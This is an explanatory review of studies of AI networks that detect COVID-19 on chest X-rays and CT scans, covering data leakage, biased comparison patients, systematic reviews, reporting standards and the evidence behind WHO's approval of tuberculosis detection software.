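In *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model for patients*, Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2021) tested a network called CovIx at four sites of NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, in Scotland. They developed it on 293,143 X-rays from several centres and tested it on 3,289 X-rays from people who came to emergency departments with symptoms of COVID-19. The AUC for COVID-19 was 0.86, with a sensitivity of up to 83%, and the network performed about as well as four radiologists. These patients were suitable for the test because doctors had to distinguish COVID-19 from other illnesses with the same symptoms.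 Drozdov and one other team member worked for Bering Limited, a London company.

*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* describes a network that ran in real time across the 12 hospitals of M Health Fairview, a Minnesota health system. Its developers combined local images with public collections, including the GitHub repository and the Valencia images, and tested the network on about 12,000 X-rays from hospitals in Indiana and Georgia. Patients with COVID-19 received significantly higher scores than those without. Groups can differ in this way even when the network misclassifies many individual patients, so the result gives little indication of how far a doctor could trust one patient's score.

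The third system had an easier task, because it had to detect pneumonia but not determine whether COVID-19 was the cause. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* reports on this network, which a national COVID-19 screening facility used to move abnormal X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. Its developers trained it first on the NIH collection and then on more than 4,000 X-rays of their own. It had an AUC of 0.95 on X-rays from daily work, with two senior radiologists supplying the reference standard. Ordering the queue is a sensible use of the network, because an error in the order does less harm than a misdiagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every film.

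Outsiders can rarely repeat an audit like DeGrave's on these systems because the images are often private. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* notes that many studies still use images that hospitals or companies do not share, and calls comparison with public data essential.

*A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks and radiologists* makes a weaker claim about early detection. It reports that a network had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%, better than five radiologists reading the same X-rays. It acknowledges that the chest X-ray is not currently a suitable test for detecting COVID-19 early. But it argues that emergency departments X-ray nearly everyone with chest symptoms before any swab, so a network that read all of those images might catch cases that no doctor had suspected. If 1,000 such patients arrived and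 100 of them had COVID-19, a network with those rates would flag 85 of the 100, along with 270 people who did not have it. A flag could be a reason to offer a swab, but about three out of four people flagged would not have COVID-19.

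## COVID-19 on CT scans: the claim to diagnose before the laboratory test

A CT scan shows the lungs without the ribs and heart in the way, so it reveals small patches of infection that a chest X-ray can miss. This made CT attractive to hospitals in China in early 2020, when RT-PCR results could take up to two days, kits were scarce, and some patients tested negative once or twice before testing positive. CT scans of some of these patients already showed ground-glass opacities, the hazy grey patches typical of early COVID-19 pneumonia. Several teams trained networks to recognise the disease on CT, and one claimed that its network could diagnose it before the laboratory test.

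### A network trained on outlined patches of lung

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning algorithm using CT images to screen for Corona virus*, proposed that a network could extract features of COVID-19 and "provide a clinical diagnosis ahead of the pathogenic test", meaning before RT-PCR. They released the work as a preprint in February 2020 and published it in *European Radiology* a year later. A different team developed COVID-Net.

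They collected scans from 259 patients at three hospitals in Xi'an and Nanchang. Of these patients, 79 had laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 and 180 had other viral pneumonias diagnosed before the outbreak. Two radiologists picked out 1,065 images in which they could see disease and outlined the affected regions by hand. Of these images, 325 came from the COVID-19 patients and 740 from the others.

Wang and colleagues used Inception v3, a network pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They kept its original filters and trained only two new fully connected layers at the end, so the CT images changed only how the network combined features it had learned to extract from everyday photographs. This is a reasonable approach with 320 training images, but it is more modest than discovering new signs of a disease.

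Wang and colleagues trained their network on 320 images from one Xi'an hospital, half of them from COVID-19 patients. They used "the remaining CT images of each case" for internal testing, so the network was tested on patients it had already seen, which is data leakage. They also measured accuracy every 100 training steps and adjusted the settings in response. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.93 on the internal test and 0.81 on 290 images from the other two hospitals. Leakage may have inflated the first figure, and differences between hospitals may have lowered the second, but the two effects can't be separated in this study.

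Even the test at the other hospitals may have been too easy, because the comparison patients had all fallen ill before the outbreak. If the hospitals changed their scanners or settings between the two periods, the network could have used those differences to separate the groups. Outlining the diseased regions removes lettering and other clues at the edges of the image, but not differences in contrast or noise, which seemed to reveal the source of the X-rays in COVIDx.

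### Which figure is the sensitivity

The abstract gives a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.83 at the outside hospitals, but the results table swaps the two numbers. The difference is large for a screening tool, which would miss a third of cases at a sensitivity of 0.67 and a sixth at 0.83.

The abstract's figures, a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.83, are probably the right ones, because they fit the image counts. The outside test set had 70 COVID-19 images and 220 others. At those rates, the network would have classified about 47 of the 70 and 183 of the 220 correctly. That is 230 of 290, or 79.3%, exactly the accuracy that Wang and colleagues report. With the two figures reversed, as in the table, it would have classified about 58 and 147 correctly, an accuracy of 71%. The reported positive predictive value of 0.55 also fits the abstract's figures (47 of 84 flagged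 images, or 0.56) better than the table's (58 of 131, or 0.44).

So the network probably missed about a third of the COVID-19 images from new hospitals. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite 0.83 in their discussion section as evidence of "relatively high sensitivity" for screening. Their internal results contain a separate error. They report an accuracy of 89.5% with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87%, but accuracy must lie between the other two because it is their average, weighted by the number of images in each group.

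The network's 79.3% accuracy on the outside images was only slightly better than the 76% a program would have achieved by answering "not COVID-19" every time. Two experienced radiologists did worse, with accuracies of about 56% and 55% on all 745 test images. But for 455 of those images, the network had trained on other images from the same patients, an advantage the radiologists didn't have.

Suppose 1,000 people have viral pneumonia and 5% of them have COVID-19. With the abstract's figures, the network would flag about 34 of the 50 COVID-19 patients and about 162 of the other 950, so only 17% of the flagged people would have COVID-19. With the table's figures the share would be 12%, so most positive results would be false whichever version is correct. Wang and colleagues raised the sensitivity to 75% and the specificity to 86% by combining several images from each outside patient. At 5%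 prevalence, 22% of the people flagged this way would have COVID-19.

### Forty-six images from fifteen patients

The evidence for diagnosis before the laboratory test comes from a separate group of 15 COVID-19 patients who had tested negative twice and then positive on a third test. They had CT scans on the same days as their tests. The network flagged 46 of the 54 images taken when the tests were negative. Wang and colleagues describe this as an accuracy of 85.2% and conclude that the algorithm has high value for screening.

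The 85% figure is really a sensitivity, because all 15 patients had COVID-19. A program that flagged every image would have scored 100%. Measuring specificity would have required patients with pneumonia and two negative tests who turned out not to have COVID-19. At the outside hospitals, the network wrongly flagged about 17% of images from people with other pneumonias. Suppose 100 patients with pneumonia have tested negative twice, and 20 of them have COVID-19. If the network flags 85% of the 20 and 17% of the rest, it flags 17 people correctly and about 14 wrongly. This might still help a doctor decide whom to isolate, but the result depends heavily on a false-alarm rate that nobody measured in such patients.

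The 54 images also came from only 15 people. Images from the same patient resemble one another, so the set carries little more information than 15 separate results. If the network had flagged 13 of the 15 patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to 98%.

More seriously, the network received only images with visible disease. Radiologists chose and outlined the lesions, and a normal scan had none to outline. The test could therefore show that the network recognised COVID-19 in lungs that already looked diseased to a radiologist, but not that it detects infection before the lungs look abnormal. In the patient whose scans Wang and colleagues reproduce, the earliest image has one lesion near the diaphragm. By the ninth day in hospital, the inflammation had spread to both lungs and the laboratory test was positive. A scan came before the positive test,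 but a radiologist had already found the lesion.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that their images came from patients with severe lung lesions at later stages of the disease and that they would need many more patients at every stage to assess early diagnosis. They also set up a website where medical staff could upload scans to test the system.

Their comparison with the laboratory test is harder to defend. They cite a detection rate of 30–50% for RT-PCR and say that their accuracy of more than 89.5% far exceeds it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy also counts correct results in people without the disease. And since every COVID-19 patient in the study eventually had a positive laboratory test, the study cannot show how many infections the test misses altogether.

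### How often the scan is normal in the first days

In *Chest CT Findings in Coronavirus Disease-19 (COVID-19)*, Bernheim, Mei and colleagues (2020) grouped 121 infected patients with symptoms at four centres in China by the time between the first symptom and the first scan. Of the 36 patients scanned within two days, 20 (56%) had a normal CT. Training a network on visible lesions may therefore limit its ability to detect the disease early.

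Other early studies found fewer normal scans, though they covered longer periods. The systematic review *Evaluating clinical characteristics studies produced early in the Covid-19 pandemic* cites one in which 10 of 47 patients (21%) had normal scans in the first four days. In another, 15% of 298 patients had a normal scan when they entered hospital, and the sooner a scan was done after the first symptoms, the more likely it was to be normal. In a third, with 543 patients, the median time from first symptoms to a diagnosis of pneumonia on CT was four days.

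Infections are even harder to detect with CT in people without symptoms. In *The role of chest CT in management of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, a study in Chongqing, China, 18 of 33 infected people without symptoms had an abnormal first scan. None of the other 15 developed an abnormality on a later scan, so earlier or repeated scanning would not have revealed their infections.

RT-PCR also misses infections at this stage. According to *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring*, the test's estimated false-negative rate is 100% on the day of infection, 38% on the day symptoms begin and 20% three days later, after which it rises again. The comparison with Bernheim's patients is rough, because the studies counted days differently and followed different people. Still, in the first two days of symptoms, a CT scan seems at least as likely to miss the infection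 as a swab is. CT would be most useful a few days later, for patients with pneumonia whose swab missed the virus, as happened with Wang's 15 patients.

### Patients whose scans looked normal

A network might in principle detect changes that radiologists cannot see in a normal-looking scan. A team in New York and China tested this in 2020, in a study that *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* rated among the 12 most mature of 463 papers. The team collected first scans from 905 patients with suspected COVID-19 at 18 centres in 13 Chinese provinces. RT-PCR was positive in 419 of them. The team counted the other 486 as uninfected only after at least two further negative tests and a period of observation. This design is better than Wang's because the comparison patients had come to hospital during the same weeks with the same suspected diagnosis.

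The developers trained one network on the scans alone and another on clinical information, such as age, exposure to infected people, fever, cough and white blood cell counts. A third system combined the two. On 279 held-out patients the results were:

| System or reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT alone | 84% | 76% | 0.86 |
| Clinical information alone | 81% | 68% | 0.80 |
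| CT and clinical information | 84% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Senior radiologist, with both | 75% | 94% | 0.84 |

The test set included 25 infected patients whose scans both of the study's radiologists had read as normal, and the radiologists classified all 25 as uninfected. The combined system flagged 17 of them. This is the strongest result in these studies for detecting disease that radiologists cannot see, but most of it did not depend on the scan, since the system that used only clinical information flagged 16. The network that used only the CT flagged 13.

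The network flagged 13 of the 25 patients (52%), and it wrongly flagged 24% of the uninfected patients in the whole test set. If its false-alarm rate on normal scans was also about 24%, it did find something in those lungs. That rate can't be measured from the 25 patients, because they were all infected. The comparison with the radiologists is also uneven, because these were patients whose scans the radiologists had read as normal. Across all the infected patients, the combined system caught 23 whom the senior radiologist missed, and the radiologist caught 10 whom the system missed. Among the uninfected, the system raised 23 false alarms that the radiologist avoided, and the radiologist raised 7 that the system avoided.

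*On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* mistakenly describes the patients with normal scans as asymptomatic, which makes the result look more like pre-symptomatic detection than it is. Hospitals had scanned and swabbed these patients because doctors suspected COVID-19, and the system used symptoms as one of its inputs.

### Distinguishing COVID-19 from other pneumonias

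Most of the other large studies tested whether a network could distinguish COVID-19 from diseases that look like it. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect COVID-19 and Community-acquired Pneumonia*, Li, Qin and colleagues assembled 4,352 scans from 3,322 patients at six hospitals, taken between August 2016 and February 2020. Their network, COVNet, detected 114 of 127 COVID-19 scans (90%) and correctly classified 294 of 307 scans without COVID-19 as negative (96%), with an AUC of 0.96. It also identified 152 of 175 scans showing community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital).

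Dadário, Paiva and colleagues responded to the study in a letter published in *Radiology* in April 2020, *Regarding "Artificial Intelligence Distinguishes COVID-19 from Community Acquired Pneumonia on Chest CT"*. They pointed out that newer network designs could match the program's performance with less computation. They also noted that Li and colleagues had not reported how well the program outlined the lungs before analysing them, and that the public code left out this step. An error in the outline would affect every later step, so the omission matters to anyone trying to reproduce the result. Dadário and colleagues called these "small issues" and did not question the choice of patients.

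The choice of patients is the more serious weakness, and Li and colleagues recognised part of it. According to HealthManagement's *AI and CT distinguish COVID-19 from pneumonia*, they wanted a future study to test COVNet against other viral pneumonias confirmed by RT-PCR. Bacterial pneumonia often looks different from COVID-19, but influenza can look almost the same. A network could therefore do well against a mixed group of pneumonias and still confuse COVID-19 with influenza, even though telling those two apart would be its main use in winter.

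*Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence system for COVID-19 diagnosis* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) included patients with influenza. Its 11,356 scans came from 9,025 people and were divided by person between training and testing. On the held-out patients, the network detected COVID-19 with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The study also compared the network with five radiologists from a Wuhan hospital, each of whom had read at least 400 COVID-19 scans. In 50 patients with either influenza or COVID-19, the network was right in 44 (88%), while the radiologists averaged 76%. The network was slightly worse than the radiologists at the simpler task of telling pneumonia from no pneumonia.

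The network may not have distinguished influenza by its effect on the lungs. Jin and colleagues measured hundreds of properties, such as texture and brightness, in the regions that most affected the score. None of the properties they selected differed significantly between influenza and COVID-19. The network may have detected a difference too fine for these measurements, or a change in how the hospitals made their scans, since all the influenza scans dated from 2016 to 2019 and all the Wuhan COVID-19 scans from February and March 2020. Similarly, it may have recognized people without pneumonia by the source of their scans, because about nine in ten of them in the training and test sets came from two public collections of lung nodule scans, which included none of the COVID-19 patients.

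Jin and colleagues also tested the network on two collections it had not trained on. On CC-CCII, a public collection, sensitivity for COVID-19 fell to 78% and specificity was 94%. On MosMedData, a collection from Russia, sensitivity was 94% but specificity was only 66%. The Russian collection contained no other pneumonias, which means the network wrongly flagged about 86 of 254 people who had no pneumonia. The AUC was still 0.93, which suggests that the scores ranked people well but the cut-off was wrong for the Russian scans. A hospital could choose a new cut-off, but it would need its own labelled scans.

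Jin and colleagues also report that the system performed equally well at different stages of the disease. They defined stage by the order of a patient's scans, so a first scan counted as stage one whether the patient had been ill for one day or ten. The result therefore doesn't show that the system detects the disease early. The finding on age may be more informative. The network did worse on younger patients, and they suggest this is because less of these patients' lung was infected. Early infections would be hard to detect for the same reason.

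*Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT* describes a network trained on 1,280 patients from several countries, and its evaluation comes closer to the test that Li and colleagues wanted. The network wrongly flagged 10% of 140 patients with other laboratory-confirmed pneumonias as having COVID-19. Across all 1,337 test patients, its sensitivity was 84% and its specificity 93%. Using scans from several countries still left a risk that the network had learned to recognize where a scan came from instead of the disease. According to Laino, Ammirabile and colleagues (2021), in *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, the COVID-19 scans came from China, Italy and Japan, and the comparison scans came from two American institutions or a public collection.

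A Belgian study avoided this problem by taking both groups from the same two hospital sites. Guiot, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of an Automated Radiomic CT Signature for Detecting COVID-19*, tested a program on 641 people from a consecutive series of patients who had chest CT in Liège. The series began in August 2019, so some of the comparison scans predate the pandemic. The program used a CNN only to outline the lungs, then used predefined formulas to calculate 166 properties. Its AUC was 0.88, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 92%. Several team members worked for OncoRadiomics, whose software they used.

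Guiot and colleagues argued that a negative predictive value of 94% justified using CT as a primary tool. This value is the share of cleared people who are free of the disease, and they calculated it by assuming that 15% of patients have COVID-19. Under the same assumption, clearing every patient would give a value of 85%.

To compare the systems, the last column of this table gives the positive predictive value at 5% prevalence:

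| System and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, outside hospitals, per image | 67% | 83% | 17% |
| Li and colleagues | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| CT and clinical information, 18 centres | 84% | 83% | 21% |
| Jin and colleagues, held-out patients | 87% | 97% | 57% |
| Jin and colleagues, CC-CCII | 78% | 94% | 39% |
| Jin and colleagues, MosMedData | 94% | 66% | 13% |
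| Guiot and colleagues | 70% | 92% | 30% |

The comparison patients differed too much for the table to rank the systems. The system tested on suspected cases from the same weeks had a harder task than COVNet, and its lower figure may be more realistic for an emergency department. The system's developers expected it to be less useful where few patients have COVID-19.

### The swab as the truth, and the advice to hospitals

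*A Pictorial Review of the Role of Imaging* cites a meta-analysis in which CT had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 37%, with RT-PCR as the reference standard. Specificity was low partly because other lung diseases look like COVID-19 on CT, and partly because swab tests missed some infections. *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* instead used CT as the reference standard for 1,014 patients in Wuhan, and found that RT-PCR had a sensitivity of only 65%. According to the pictorial review, this figure underestimates RT-PCR because some people with abnormal scans had other diseases.

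The same review reports that 74–88% of sputum samples and 53–73% of nasal swabs were positive in the first two weeks after symptoms began. These rates are well above the 30–50% that Wang and colleagues cited, but a second test could still detect infections that the first one misses.

Radiologists' organisations did not think CT should be that test for everyone. In March 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2020) advised doctors not to use CT to screen for COVID-19 or as a first-line test. It warned that abnormal scans are not specific to the disease and that a normal scan does not rule it out. A CT room might also have to stand empty for about an hour after each infected patient while the air cleared, which reduces the advantage of a program that takes ten seconds per case, as Wang's did. Applied Radiology's *COVID-19 Diagnostic Imaging Recommendations* reports that the Fleischner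 Society, an international society for chest radiology, also supported imaging only in limited circumstances.

According to Laino and colleagues, the World Health Organization's advice allowed wider use of CT. Doctors could use imaging for diagnosis when RT-PCR was unavailable or slow, or when a first test was negative but they still strongly suspected COVID-19. In the last situation, the disease is common among the people scanned. If half of them had COVID-19 and Wang's network kept its per-patient sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 86%, then 84% of those it flagged would have the disease. It would also miss one in four infected patients, so doctors would still have to isolate and retest the people it cleared.

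## What systematic reviews found in the COVID-19 imaging studies

The COVID-19 networks described so far are a small part of what developers produced in 2020, and might be worse than most. Two large reviews examined the rest, and one of these reviews covered only imaging. For that review, a team led from the University of Cambridge searched for every paper and preprint from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that introduced a machine learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting how ill a patient would become, from chest X-rays or CT scans. The team concluded in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

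### How 2,212 papers became 62

The search found 2,212 papers, or 2,150 without duplicates. The reviewers kept 415 after reading titles and abstracts, and 320 after reading the full texts. They judged that only 62 of those 320 described their method well enough for someone else to repeat it.

Two people assessed each paper independently. The reviewers checked papers on deep learning, which uses many-layered networks such as CNNs, against an earlier version of the CLAIM checklist and made eight of its items compulsory. Papers that used older methods, in which engineers choose the image properties to measure, had to score at least 6 out of 36 on a different checklist. The reviewers judged only what was in each paper, even if the missing details could be found in code the developers had posted online.

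Of 254 deep learning papers, 215 failed, and about half of those lacked three or more of the eight items. The most common omission, in 132 papers, was an explanation of how the developers chose their final model. A team that trains twenty versions and reports the one with the best test result will overstate the model's accuracy, and without this explanation readers cannot tell whether that happened. The descriptions of how the developers prepared the images were inadequate in 125 papers. Image preparation can change the result, as the Chicago team found when it resized its X-rays.

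The reviewers acknowledged that this check had excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals, including *Radiology* and *Cell*, for poor documentation. The 62 remaining papers were therefore the best documented, but did not necessarily have the best networks.

### The commonest faults

The Cambridge team rated 55 of the 62 papers at high risk of bias, meaning that a flaw in the study had probably distorted its results. The other seven had an unclear risk of bias in at least one respect. The most common problem was the choice of patients, for which 45 papers were at high risk and only six at low risk.

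Sixteen of the 62 papers took their comparison images from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays. Its patients were children aged one to five, which the papers commonly failed to mention, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A small child's chest differs from an adult's in size and proportions, so a network could separate the two groups by age alone. It might have an AUC close to 1.0 in such a test and then flag almost everyone in an adult emergency department as having COVID-19. The Cambridge team cites an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images and could still tell this collection from the GitHub repository of COVID-19 images, with an AUC of at least 0.92.

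Researchers often combined several public collections and released the result under a new name, which could hide duplicate images. The Cambridge team called these "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such dataset merged two collections without realising that the first already contained the second. A developer can then train on one collection and test on another that includes the same images. Suppose a network is trained on 500 X-rays and tested on an "external" set of 800 that includes those 500. If it gets all the familiar images right and 70% of the new ones, its measured accuracy is 89%. One of the 62 papers reported an external test on a collection that included both of its training collections.

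Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, identified more than a hundred public collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays, but only nine had enough documentation for a proper assessment of bias. Some of the others contained only images, with no further information, and some were assembled from unrelated case reports. The team also excluded merged collections, because these have every fault of the collections they combine and let a network learn which collection an image came from. Most of the collections used in 201 peer-reviewed papers were not among the nine. The team suspected that the main obstacle to useful networks was the data, not the learning methods. This fits DeGrave's audit, in which changing the network's design made little difference.

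Many test sets were also small. Of the 32 diagnostic papers whose test images the Cambridge team could count, only six tested on more than 1,000 images. One early CT study in the BMJ review described below tested its model on 27 people, 11 of whom had COVID-19. It reported 100% sensitivity, but with only 11 patients the true figure could plausibly be as low as 72%.

Forty-eight of the 62 papers reported tests only on images from the same source as the training images. Thirteen reported an external test, including one that had reused its training images.

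Most papers also gave a sensitivity and a specificity without stating the cut-off, so readers could not check whether the developers had fixed it before the test. According to the Cambridge team, the US Food and Drug Administration would reject a medical device application that left this out.

The reviewers also raised problems that affect early diagnosis. Many papers compared their network with RT-PCR after using RT-PCR to decide who was ill, so no network could appear more accurate than RT-PCR. Papers also rarely reported the time between the scan and the swab. Public collections probably contained too many severe cases, although the reviewers noted that the most useful programs would be those that diagnose the disease early.

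### The BMJ's living review

The second review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), covered every kind of prediction model for COVID-19, including those based on symptoms and blood tests. The *BMJ* published the first version in April 2020, and the team updated it four times as new studies came out, which is why it is called a living review.

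Two reviewers independently assessed each model with PROBAST, a standard set of questions about risk of bias, which the Cambridge team also used. PROBAST covers four areas:

- **Participants:** whether the people in the study resemble those on whom doctors would use the model.
- **Predictors:** whether the information the model uses would be available at the time, and whether researchers measured it in the same way for everyone.
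- **Outcome:** whether researchers determined who was ill by the same method for everyone, without being influenced by the predictors.
- **Analysis:** whether there were enough patients, and whether the researchers dealt properly with missing data and overfitting.

A model is rated low risk overall only if it is low risk in all four areas, and high risk in any one area makes it high risk overall.

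The third update of Wynants and colleagues' review, covering studies found up to July 2020, was the last to assess imaging models. It included 232 models, of which 75 diagnosed COVID-19 from images. They rated 226 of the 232 at high risk of bias, six as unclear and none as low. The final version, completed in July 2022, lists 731 models but still only 75 for diagnosis from images, because the team had stopped assessing new ones. By then, laboratory tests were widely available, which removed much of the original reason for building these networks.

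In 73% of the imaging studies, the researchers selected patients in an unsuitable way or did not describe how they selected them. In 52%, it was unclear whether the people without COVID-19 were patients with suspected COVID-19, the group on whom doctors would use the model. One study in the first update tested its network on patients from China and comparison scans from the United States and reported an AUC of 0.996. COVNet, whose AUC of 0.96 was among the most impressive results on CT, was also rated at high risk of bias.

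The reviewers also looked for evidence of calibration, meaning that a doctor can read a model's score as a probability of disease. Only one of the imaging models had a published calibration plot, and that model appeared to be well calibrated on outside patients.

### What a high risk of bias means

A risk-of-bias rating describes a study, not the network it tests. If one team tests a network on 27 people and another tests the same network on 2,700 well-chosen patients, the first study will get a worse rating. So the reviews do not show that all of these networks fail. The Cambridge team concluded that no paper combined a reproducible description, good development practice and sufficient external testing, but a badly documented network could still be accurate.

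The reviews show how common the faults were, which no study of a single network could do. The X-ray experiments by DeGrave's and Dhont's teams show how much such faults can matter, but only for the networks they tested. Together, the reviews and experiments make it reasonable to distrust a high accuracy figure from this period unless the developers had tested the network on suitable patients from elsewhere.

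Wynants and colleagues expected models to perform worse in practice than reported, and the final version of their review gives some support for this. Among models that predict how patients will fare, new models at low risk of bias had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.93. Existing models that other researchers tested on new patients, again in studies at low risk of bias, had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.78. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy might fall, because the two groups contained mostly different models, none was an imaging model for diagnosis, and all the tests on new patients came from one British study of 411 people.

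PROBAST was also a poor fit for neural networks. Reviewers using it must judge whether the predictors are suitable, but the features that a network extracts are not listed anywhere, so the Cambridge team could not do this for 38 of its 62 papers. The tool also requires a minimum number of patients per predictor, which makes little sense for a network with millions of parameters. The team instead set reasonable but arbitrary limits, treating fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as high risk and more than 2,000 as low risk.

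Even a good rating would not have shown that a model was reliable. DeGrave and colleagues warned that an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both the training and test hospitals.

### The standards that followed

Three newer standards address these problems. Two specify what researchers should report, and the third helps readers judge whether the results are trustworthy. The distinction matters because a paper could openly report that its comparison patients were small children, and its results still would not show how well the model works in adults.

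TRIPOD, the 2015 reporting standard for prediction models, has 22 items. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* explains that it was designed when most models were built with regression, a simpler statistical method. Collins, Moons and colleagues replaced it in April 2024 with TRIPOD+AI, described in *TRIPOD+AI statement*. Several of them, including Wynants, had worked on the BMJ review. The new standard's 27 items apply to models built with either regression or machine learning. Researchers must describe where their data came from, why they had enough patients, how they prepared the data, and how they built and tested the model. They must also say whether other people can obtain the data and the code. A COVID-19 paper that followed TRIPOD+AI would have had to disclose most of the faults described above.

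*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, September 2025) applies to studies that measure how accurately an AI system diagnoses a disease. It requires researchers to state, among other things, what the system is for and how it would fit into existing clinical work. This would have been useful in 2020, when many COVID-19 papers did not make clear whether their network was meant to replace the swab test, supplement it or change the order in which radiologists read scans.

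PROBAST+AI is the updated tool for judging risk of bias. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it, describes 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the same four areas as the earlier version. Separating them makes sense because a network trained on poor data may still be tested well. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, another review that used the tool, reports that the analysis section now also covers data leakage.

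How closely researchers follow these standards is less clear. *AI in Healthcare*, an article on a Springer Nature website, refers to findings that only a fraction of published medical AI studies follow all the recommended reporting practices. Most of the dental X-ray studies also did not confirm that they had split their data by patient. Neither finding is about infectious disease, but there is no obvious reason why studies of lungs or blood films would do much better. Most studies published in 2025 and early 2026 were also designed before STARD-AI existed.

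Completed checklists are weak evidence of compliance because researchers fill them in themselves. In one team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the answers only list where the paper covers each item, such as "abstract" or "Introduction; paragraph 4". Readers still have to check those passages to see whether the information is there and whether the method was sound.

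## Tuberculosis software on chest X-rays: the evidence behind the WHO approvals

Independent researchers have tested tuberculosis software far more thoroughly than most of the COVID-19 networks. Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that drugs can cure, but health services often miss it. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) report that 3.1 million of the 10.6 million people who fell ill in 2022 went undetected. Chest X-rays catch more cases than asking about symptoms, but the countries with the most tuberculosis have too few radiologists. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended software as an alternative to human readers, and in June 2025 it approved six products.

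Computer-aided detection (CAD) products score a frontal X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Anyone who scores above a cut-off gives a sample of sputum, the phlegm coughed up from the lungs, for a laboratory test. Many programmes use Xpert, an automated test that detects the bacterium's DNA but costs too much to offer to everyone. The software only selects people for testing, and the sputum test confirms the disease. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary sputum test, but a missed case is more serious because someone with an infectious disease goes home untested.

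In its 2021 guideline, WHO distinguishes triage from screening. Triage means sorting people who come to a clinic, typically 10–20% of whom have tuberculosis. Screening means looking for the disease in people who have not sought care, usually fewer than 5% of whom have it. WHO's 2014 target for a screening test was a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%. Software that exactly met the target would flag 390 of 1,000 people at a clinic where 15% had tuberculosis, and 135 of the 390 would have the disease. In a village where 2% had it, the software would flag 312 of 1,000 people, 18 of whom would have it. Testing only those 312 people would miss 2 of the village's 20 cases but avoid testing the other 688 people.

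### From research networks to commercial products

Many early tuberculosis networks were never used outside the research groups that built them. Harris and colleagues found in their review that studies of such networks tended to report better results than evaluations of finished products. In an earlier document on chest X-rays, summarised by the infectious disease association WAidid, WHO described the software as promising but said it needed further evaluation before WHO could issue guidance.

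Companies meanwhile trained networks on much larger private collections. JF Healthcare, a Chinese company, used about 300,000 X-rays from township hospitals (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*). In 2019, researchers led by Zhi Zhen Qin of the Stop TB Partnership, a Geneva organisation, compared three systems at several sites. They reported that the software could cut the number of Xpert tests by 66% and still catch at least 95% of cases (Qin, Sander and colleagues, 2019, *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*). The same cut-off gave different results at different sites.

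Google also tested its tuberculosis network, working with a Zambian research centre. The study, *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,978 adults and had ten radiologists read the X-rays. Nexus, a South African product that runs on a Google research model, came on the market in late 2023.

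By May 2024, 16 products were for sale, but most of the evidence concerned only a few of them. Qin's team searched for studies that had tested commercial software against a laboratory test and found 18. Fifteen included CAD4TB, and three of the 18 had authors with a commercial interest in that product.

### The evidence for the 2021 recommendation

WHO accepted only independent evaluations on images that no developer had had access to. It found three, and each tested the same three products: CAD4TB version 6 from Delft Imaging in the Netherlands, Lunit INSIGHT CXR from South Korea and qXR version 2 from Qure.ai in India. By January 2020, only these products had a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European rules. The panel that wrote the recommendation did not know which results belonged to which brand.

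The evaluators set each program's cut-off so that it caught about 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. They then compared its specificity with that of people reading the same X-rays. WHO reported the results as ranges:

| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening | People | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
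| Triage | People | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The differences in specificity greatly affect how many people are sent for a sputum test. Among 1,000 people of whom 20 have tuberculosis, software with 66% specificity would flag about 350 for testing, and software with 23% specificity would flag about 770. Even the best specificity in screening was below WHO's 70% target. The cut-offs were chosen after the results were known, which may make the software look slightly more accurate than it is.

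WHO did not average the results, citing methodological problems. An average of results as far apart as 23% and 66% would not have described any of the evaluations. They covered different settings and populations, including prisoners, asylum seekers and villagers, and the same product at the same cut-off performed differently from place to place.

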